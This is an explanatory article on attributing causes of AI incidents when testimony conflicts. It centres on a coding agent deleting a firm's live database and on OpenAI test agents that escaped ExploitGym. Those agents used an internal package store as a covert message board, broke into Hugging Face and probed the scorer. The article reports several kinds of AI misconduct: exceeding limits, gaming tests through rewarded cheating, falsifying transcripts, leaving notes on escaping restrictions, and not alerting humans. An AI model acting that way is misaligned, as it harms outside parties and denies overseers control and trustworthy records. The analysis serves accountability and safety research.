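# Methods for attributing the causes of AI incidents when testimony is contested

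## What it means to name the cause of an AI incident

Attributing the cause of an AI incident means finding out why an AI system did harm or came close to doing it. Investigators work from records and from what people tell them, and either can mislead. The people who know most about a system are usually those who built or ran it. They may be sued or fired over what investigators find, and some have signed agreements not to talk. Testimony is contested when statements about an incident conflict, or when the people making them have reasons to shade or withhold what they know. AI incidents are unusual in that investigators can also question the system involved, but its answers will be fluent whether or not they are true.

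Most of the methods come from older fields, including accident investigation, intelligence analysis and probability theory. All the methods depend on some agreement about what an incident is and what can count as its cause.

### What counts as an AI incident

Two definitions are in wide use. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the first, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, including near misses, count as AI hazards.

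The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written for a public archive of reported cases, defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. An event counts as near harm if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The harm only has to be alleged because the database records public claims without ruling on them.

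Both collections include an event from April 2026, but neither entry is a finding about its cause. A coding agent, a language model that carries out software tasks with real tools, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the event as an incident because the harm was real and not just potential. The AI Incident Database files Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) under a title in which the agent "reportedly" deleted the data.

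For studying causes, it is more useful to define an AI incident broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does, because near misses also have causes. Legal definitions, which determine who has to report what, are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which an advanced model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has yet come to harm.

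### Four questions in one

"Why did it happen?" sounds like a single question, but it runs four together:

1. What did the system do? Which commands ran, in what order, and with what result?
2. Why did the model behave that way, given its training, its instructions and the material in front of it?
3. Why did the safeguards (permissions, confirmations, monitors, backups) not stop it?
4. Why did the organisation allow those conditions?

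In the PocketOS case, the parties largely agree on what the system did. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token, a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the block of storage that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The reason the model guessed when it could have asked is much less clear, and Anthropic had not replied to Live Science's request for comment when the article appeared.

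Railway has explained its safeguards in detail. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the token carried the broadest access Railway offers, and that a deletion sent through the programming interface took effect at once, whereas dashboard users had 48 hours to undo one. Abdelwahab also addresses the underlying conditions, conceding that Railway's set-up process made an over-broad token the easiest kind to create. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames a whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds protections.

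Crane puts more of the blame on Railway's architecture than on the agent, while Railway's post focuses on the agent's decision to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. Crane may well be right about the safeguards and Railway about the agent's behaviour, in which case an investigator who treats the two accounts as incompatible will reject a true statement.

Formal reports can differ in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers all four questions, from the agents' actions to weak escalation of early warnings inside the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for the outside research groups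 METR and Redwood Research, focused on what the agents did and why. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, so the fact that they don't mention a failure of escalation is not evidence that there wasn't one.

### But-for causes, contributing causes and root causes

A but-for cause is a factor without which the incident would not have happened. As a practical version of this test, Atherton and McGregor have their editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system's action, output or omission. If not, they count the system as implicated. They warn that this finding does not make the system the sole cause, prove a technical defect or show that the developer broke the law.

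A dispute over an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 depends on this test. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that a coding agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the interruption came from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Gizmodo pointed out that no person had made the error, though it granted that one could have.

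Gizmodo has the stronger argument on that narrow point. The but-for test applies to the outage that occurred, so it doesn't matter that other tools might have caused a similar one. If the reported account is right, the service would have stayed up if either the agent's decision or the misconfigured permission had been absent. That makes both but-for causes, so "not AI" has to be a claim about something else, perhaps about which cause to repair or whom to blame.

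The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose an agent sends a command to delete a database and, in the same second, a faulty clean-up script sends the same command. If only one of them had sent it, the data would still have been lost. The test therefore implies that neither the agent nor the script caused the loss, which is absurd, since nothing else touched the data. Lawyers know this problem from the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house.

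One repair is to count a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The agent's command and its permission to delete were together enough to destroy the database, but the permission alone was not. The same holds for the script's command and its permission, so both commands count as causes. The problem of redundant causes also arises in real AI incidents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If almost any one of them had been absent, the attack would very likely still have gone ahead, yet it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped to cause it.

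Contributing causes, a looser category, are factors that made the incident more likely or worse, whether or not they were necessary. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery in combination. It may be impossible to say which change was necessary, but it can still make sense to ask which ones made the flattery more likely. Official forms differ in how they treat this distinction. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's reporting framework separates direct causes from contributing factors, while the European Commission's template starts with the likely cause and leaves definitive root causes to the final report.

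A root cause is the underlying condition that investigators settle on as the one to fix. Causes form chains with no natural stopping point. At PocketOS, an investigator could stop at the stray token, at the missing delay on deletions (which Railway has since added) or, like Crane, at the habits of an industry. Each choice makes a different party responsible for the fix. Ezell and colleagues treat this as an advantage. When hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into leaking private data, one party can improve the filtering of the agent's inputs and another can block the page. But the choice also leaves room for self-interest, since an investigator may prefer to stop at a cause that someone else has to fix.

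Legal fault is separate from all of these. It depends on whether a person or company failed in a duty they owed to others. Railway's interface carried out a properly authenticated request, as its customers' automated scripts relied on it to do. That was a but-for cause of the deletion, but a court would have to decide whether it also breached any duty. Fault can also exist without causation, as when a firm neglects a monitor that would have missed the event anyway.

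### The witnesses and how their testimony fails

Staff often know best how the failure happened, but they may have careers to protect or grievances to air. The Decoder's summary does not name the senior employee who told the Financial Times that the Amazon outages were "entirely foreseeable". The company holds the fullest records but usually has the most to lose. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders.

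The injured party sees the harm directly but sees little of what caused it. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he described the deletion in public. An honest account can also go out of date quickly, as his did. Tom's Hardware reported that he had no recovery solution from Railway, but Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data.

Outside investigators also have something at stake, though less. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They also say they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

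When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given. Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that earlier studies found they tend to appease the user. A model might produce much the same apology whether the problem lay in its training, its instructions or a misleading file, so even if the apology is accurate in every detail, it does little to show which of these caused the incident.

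Testimony can fail because witnesses honestly disagree, having seen different parts of the event or answered different questions. It can also fail because witnesses know relevant facts but are limited in what they may say by contract, legal advice, fear of dismissal or secrecy. Witnesses may also deceive, and records can be falsified too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, the stored records of their runs. Honest disagreement, constraint and deception are hard to tell apart from outside, because a gap in someone's story may mean that they don't know, can't say or are hiding something.

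### An invented case: the deleted database

Real cases come with disputed facts, so a hypothetical case with fixed facts is useful. Suppose a company sells a coding agent to a chain of dental clinics. The chain asks the agent to clear out a cluttered test environment, and the agent deletes a database that turns out to hold the clinics' live appointments.

The company blames a permissions error. It says that a token meant only for the test environment also gave access to the live one, and that the model behaved normally. An engineer whom the company dismissed shortly after the deletion blames a training change. Two weeks before the incident, the company had released a version trained to finish tasks with fewer pauses for approval. A colleague who worked on that version is bound by a confidentiality agreement and says nothing. When questioned afterwards, the model generated a third explanation,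 that its instructions were to delete everything without a "keep" label and the live database had no such label.

There is reason to treat every speaker's account with caution or doubt. A permissions error is cheaper for the company to fix than a model, and the engineer is contesting the dismissal. The colleague's silence reveals very little, because the agreement would require it whichever account is true. The accounts also overlap. The token explains why nothing stopped the deletion, while the training change and the missing label are rival explanations of why the agent attempted it, so the company could be right about the token and wrong about the model. Asking whether the previous version of the model would have deleted the database, given the same token and instructions, would better distinguish the accounts. The engineer's account implies that it probably would not have, while the model's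 implies that it would.

Careful interviewing, with legal protection where it exists, may establish what the colleague is free to say. Investigators can also check the logs to see whether the instruction about labels was ever there. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), they score each piece of evidence against every explanation and keep the explanation with the least evidence against it. In root-cause analysis, they work backwards from the deletion through the conditions that made it possible, looking for the one to fix. Bayesian reconstruction starts from how often each kind of cause occurs and adjusts those odds according to how much more probable each piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. In a replay, investigators run the same model again in the same or a slightly changed situation to see whether the deletion recurs. Incident databases contain comparable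 past cases, which give at least a rough idea of how often a permissions error is the cause.

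## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and its differing explanations

OpenAI's agents left their cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Several parties have since explained the incident publicly, at different times and with different information. Their explanations don't all agree, and OpenAI has given more than one.

### The test and the models

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. A program called the scorer then marks the answer. The instructions warned agents that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

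Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended weakness doesn't work in about 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI reports in its technical report of 26 August that 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any of its models before the incident. These figures can both be right because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag without using the intended weakness.

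Two models took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The research model is similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI trained it, among other things, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI ran both models without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products because it wanted to measure their full ability.

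OpenAI's description of the research model changed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The later wording is more precise, but anyone who relied on the first statement could reasonably have concluded that an upcoming product had carried out the attack.

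### Warning signs from May to July

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. Many of the agents had no internet access but could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access, as well as an agent using the message board.

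On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring alert led staff to the run, and they recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders who investigated on 5 July found signs that someone had taken administrator control. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known flaw and brought up a clean copy on 6 July, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

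OpenAI states that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. If that is accurate, OpenAI staff had seen the board at least twice, but the knowledge had not reached the people who most needed it when testing restarted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

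OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether it should have responded earlier. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", admitting only that an earlier response was possible. In a summary post published the same day, it writes that they "should have", admitting a failure. An investigator who quoted only one of these statements would misstate the company's position.

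### The attack

By the evening of 8 July, agents in the new test runs had regained internet access and built another message board inside Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this board by 13 July. All of the roughly 700 attackers came from it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. The impossible tasks seem to have driven many of them to the board, since OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved.

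On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents found a way to read private files from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By the end they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

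At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed these runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face made the intrusion public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reconstructed the agents' actions from more than 17,000 logged events but still didn't know which model they used. It said the model could have been either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available one with no restrictions. The attack actually came from a test that had escaped from a leading AI company,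 a possibility the disclosure didn't mention.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its investigation. The two companies had gathered these records separately, so the evidence linking the agents to the intrusion is far stronger than an admission alone would be.

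OpenAI wrote in its statement of 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but it makes OpenAI look better than the full chronology does. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it, and OpenAI at first saw no connection between the alert and the attack.

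More detail followed in stages. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Hugging Face had just released a detailed technical timeline. OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and Wijk and colleagues published theirs.

The two August reports are not fully independent. OpenAI drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who relied on data from OpenAI and conversations with its researchers. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims. Where the reports agree, it may be only because they share a source.

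### The explanations side by side

Outside commentators also tried to explain the incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* is a blog essay written before OpenAI had released evidence on whether the model "knew" its actions were wrong. Willison (2026) is a comment posted after the Black Hat talk. The table lists their explanations alongside those of the main investigators.

| Who and when | Explanation | Question it answers |
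|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | The agents wanted the answers to the test. | What were the agents after? |
| Astral Codex Ten, before the August reports | The model pursued success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. | Why did the model behave this way? |
| Willison, 8 August | The training of a new model is probably the key to what went wrong. | Where did the behaviour come from? |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | Most agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. | What were the agents after? |
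| OpenAI, 26 August | Safeguards were missing or failed, and staff did not escalate early warnings. | Why did nothing stop the agents? |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Training had rewarded cheating, and an unusual set of conditions then came together. | Where did the behaviour come from? |
| Critics of OpenAI, after 26 August | Those conditions are normal in AI development and will recur. | Which underlying problem needs fixing? |

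The explanations conflict most clearly over what the agents were after. In July, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to models "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. They used an AI model to classify the reasons in the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They found that 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' runs. When the classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

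These numbers are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose.

The agents trying to pass the test cared more about the scorer than about the answers because, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped that Hugging Face held records that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check which weakness they had used, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

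This account explains why agents kept attacking after they had the answers, which the July account does not. OpenAI accepts this in its August post, writing that reasoning about the scorer kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. But in the same post it calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Both statements can be true if some agents wanted solutions and others wanted to fool the scorer. The July claim that all the evidence pointed to a search for solutions is much harder to defend.

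### Why nothing stopped the agents

OpenAI's explanation of why the safeguards failed fits either motive, because it concerns the agents' environment rather than their aims. OpenAI says that before the incident, automated monitors read the chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It also says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

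That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim about a system it had expanded after learning what to look for. An alert also would not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June, found the message board and still let the run continue. The missing monitors and the weak escalation therefore look like separate contributing causes.

OpenAI also points to the protections in its products. After the incident, it ran a new version of the test and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. This is good evidence that the bare test set-up made the attack more likely, but it does not explain why the model was inclined to break into other systems.

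### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If an agent cheats undetected, training strengthens the cheating. OpenAI found examples of this. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often.

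The agents' communication followed a slightly different pattern. Over one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of legitimate training that rewards agents for working together through an approved tool.

These findings support the earlier guesses by Astral Codex Ten and Willison. They also bear on whether the model "knew" that what it was doing was wrong, which Astral Codex Ten could not answer at the time. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical, so ignorance of the limits is a poor explanation of the attack. A few agents declined to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only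 three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

OpenAI's conclusion is more reassuring than its evidence. Its technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

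Critics reply that OpenAI treats the incident as a set of separate faults to patch, when the deeper problem is that the model looks for ways to cheat at all. They also deny that the conditions came together by chance. They argue that a persistent agent with an impossible task keeps trying other routes, which is how it comes across a message board. Large collections of tasks will always include some broken ones, and companies train for persistence because customers want it.

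The critics have the better case on whether this was a rare coincidence. Several researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and OpenAI's training data show the behaviour getting worse before the test began. An attack of this size on another company may still be rare. The critics' larger claim, that patching one cheat after another will leave the model still inclined to cheat, is harder to judge from a single incident. OpenAI does plan to go beyond patches, and says it is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

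Both sides accept that impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents contributed to the incident. Much of their dispute is about the root cause, meaning which underlying condition has to change.

### Questions the August reports leave open

The largest gap concerns how the behaviour arose in training. The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded this question, and OpenAI, citing intellectual property, removed some details about the research model's training and use from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The public explanation is therefore based on OpenAI's review of its own records.

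Those records show that the behaviour grew during training, but they don't isolate a cause. At least three candidates were present over the same weeks, and each could produce a rising trend: rewards for undetected cheating, training in teamwork, and access to the first message board. OpenAI writes only that the rewarded probing "may have contributed". Comparing versions of the model trained with and without each candidate could separate them, but OpenAI has cut off access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

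OpenAI has also not explained why its on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or what became of the observation in late May. It says it is still reviewing its processes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted what the company had yet to disclose.

Some testimony suggests a longer history. The think tank CNAS (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. It also cited a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. In late July, CNAS said it was unclear whether those notes were connected to the attack. OpenAI later said that agents had been leaving notes since May, which makes a connection more plausible but does not establish that these were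 the same notes.

Finally, the outsiders' investigation covered events only up to 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents broke deep into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the public account of that episode comes from OpenAI. The company says that this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. However, the earlier agents' activity did affect the later episode. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access using tools and key material that the earlier agents had left behind.

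## How witnesses are constrained and how investigators get usable statements

Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face incident comes from people who work for OpenAI or who needed its permission to investigate. Most AI incidents are like this. Witnesses speak under legal and practical limits, and each limit distorts their testimony differently. An investigator who knows which limit applies can often find another way to establish the same fact.

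### What keeps witnesses from speaking

Confidentiality agreements are the most common limit on witnesses. A company can publish flattering details while its employees must keep quiet about awkward ones, so the public record can become lopsided without anyone lying. Some agreements also forbid people to disclose that they exist. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, and the terms forbade them to mention the promise. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was contractually bound to silence. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Weeks later, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former staff of both companies wrote that broad confidentiality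 agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside.

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential conversations with its lawyers out of court. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal inquiry. The privilege covers the conversation but not the facts discussed in it, so an outsider cannot demand to know what an engineer told the lawyers but can still ask what the logs showed. The company owns the privilege and can waive it, so it can release the findings that help it and withhold the rest.

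Legal privilege can also prevent evidence from being created. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often discourage technical investigators from writing a final report, in case a court later orders its release.

A lawsuit, or the expectation of one, makes people careful with phrases like "should have". OpenAI's two August texts differ on that phrase, though no public evidence shows that lawyers influenced the wording. The injured side has the opposite incentive, to name a cause that someone with money controlled. Messages that staff sent one another during the incident are often more useful than either side's later statements, because the writers were trying to fix a problem and were not yet defending a position.

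Trade secrecy biases explanations of incidents away from training. A company can discuss a leaked credential or a missing monitor without helping its competitors much, but its training methods are among its most valuable assets. Investigators who mainly see evidence about servers and permissions will tend to attribute incidents to those. The gap in the public account of the research model's training fits this pattern.

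Fear of dismissal is harder to correct for. Staff who want to keep their jobs may repeat management's account. People who have left can be more candid, but some left angry, and their knowledge stops on the day they lost access, so it helps to interview both groups.

Investigators can have a similar fear. An outside group working at a company's invitation may soften a finding to avoid losing future invitations from that company or others.

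All of these have partial remedies. In the invented case of the dental clinics, the investigator could ask the company to release the silent colleague in writing from the confidentiality agreement for a short list of specific questions. If the company refuses, the investigator can ask the colleague which documents exist, if the agreement allows that, and then request them from the company. The notes should record "cannot say", "will not say" and "does not know" as different answers. The weight a silence deserves depends on how likely the witness would be to stay silent under each explanation.

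### Honest mistakes and early interviews

Witnesses' accounts can conflict even when nobody has pressured them. Memory changes with each retelling and picks up details from other people's accounts. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people videos of the same event, filmed from different angles so that each person saw details the other could not. When the pairs discussed the event before giving their individual accounts, 71% of the witnesses reported at least one detail they could only have learned from the other person.

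The wording of a question can also change the answer. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated about 40 miles an hour on average, while those who were asked about cars that "hit" each other estimated an average of 34.

Knowing the outcome distorts judgement as well. Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

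These findings support interviewing each person separately, with open-ended questions, before the group meets to agree on what happened. This is hard in a software company, where staff handle an incident together in a shared chat channel and often hold a joint review within days. If the review has already happened, the investigator should at least find out who attended and what they heard.

The interview should start with a broad request, such as "tell me everything you remember from the moment the alert arrived", and let the witness finish. Specific questions come next. Logs and other people's statements come last, because a witness who has seen a log can no longer say what they remember without it. The cognitive interview, a method that psychologists developed for police work, follows roughly this order and adds memory aids such as mentally returning to the scene. Memon, Meissner and Fraser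 (2010) reviewed 25 years of studies and found that the method produced many more correct details than standard interviews, with a small increase in wrong ones.

To limit hindsight bias, investigators can ask what witnesses knew at the time and what else needed their attention. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents' message board on 27 June and let the test continue, which looks reckless to anyone who knows about the attack two weeks later. Investigators could ask them how many similar alerts they had handled that month, what they thought the board was for, and what would have been lost by stopping the run. Their answers might suggest carelessness or a reasonable decision based on poor information, which would need different fixes.

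These measures mainly keep honest witnesses from contaminating their own evidence, which makes the remaining contradictions more informative, but the measures will not catch a good liar.

### The terms of the outside investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research got access to OpenAI's researchers late. Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended and eight days after OpenAI's first public explanation. They asked to meet researchers who were investigating the incident and spoke with nine of them in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put together the data. These conversations were closer to briefings from fellow investigators than to witness interviews. They were unlikely to explain the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope.

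OpenAI set the period the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides also agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched a general plan METR had published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. This was a fair question, and the impossible tasks turned out to matter a great deal. But the agreed list left out three topics from METR's plan: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The inquiry was therefore far better placed to find causes in the test than in the model's history.

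The terms loosened over time. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra time changed what they could conclude. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way over-represents attackers, so it could not show what share of the agents on the message board had joined in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators also learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the messages, was an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage of a project.

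OpenAI used its right to redact to limit the investigators to printing 30 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. In return, OpenAI had promised at the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

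These terms were better than those of an earlier review. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss for dangerous uses, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. A right to delete secrets gives a company less control than a right to approve the whole text, and readers of the 2026 report at least know roughly where the deletions are.

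Critics replied that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the evidence and could edit the result, and everyone involved knew it could decline to invite METR next time. Several of these critics praised the investigators' work but said OpenAI was getting credit for outside scrutiny without submitting to much of it.

Wijk and colleagues had already conceded that concern about future cooperation affected their drafting, explaining that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They still stand by their conclusions, and add that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and that the exercise set a good precedent.

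The critics are right about the structure. But OpenAI's control did not prevent embarrassing findings within the agreed scope. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's July account of what the agents were after and described in detail how agents knowingly went beyond their task. Pressure from OpenAI would more likely have softened the report's emphasis or kept topics out of it. Readers can therefore give its positive findings considerable weight but can infer almost nothing from what it omits.

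### The dismissals of October 2026

Five weeks after the August reports, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that the case concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

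Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human overseers. By their account, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

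The letter says that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. It says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source of an article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model. They say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them a rumour about a shared board-level memo.

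*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI gave the executive's email as its reason for firing her. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects that explanation. On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and reported its statement that it does not dismiss anyone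 for raising concerns. The company also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, and praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

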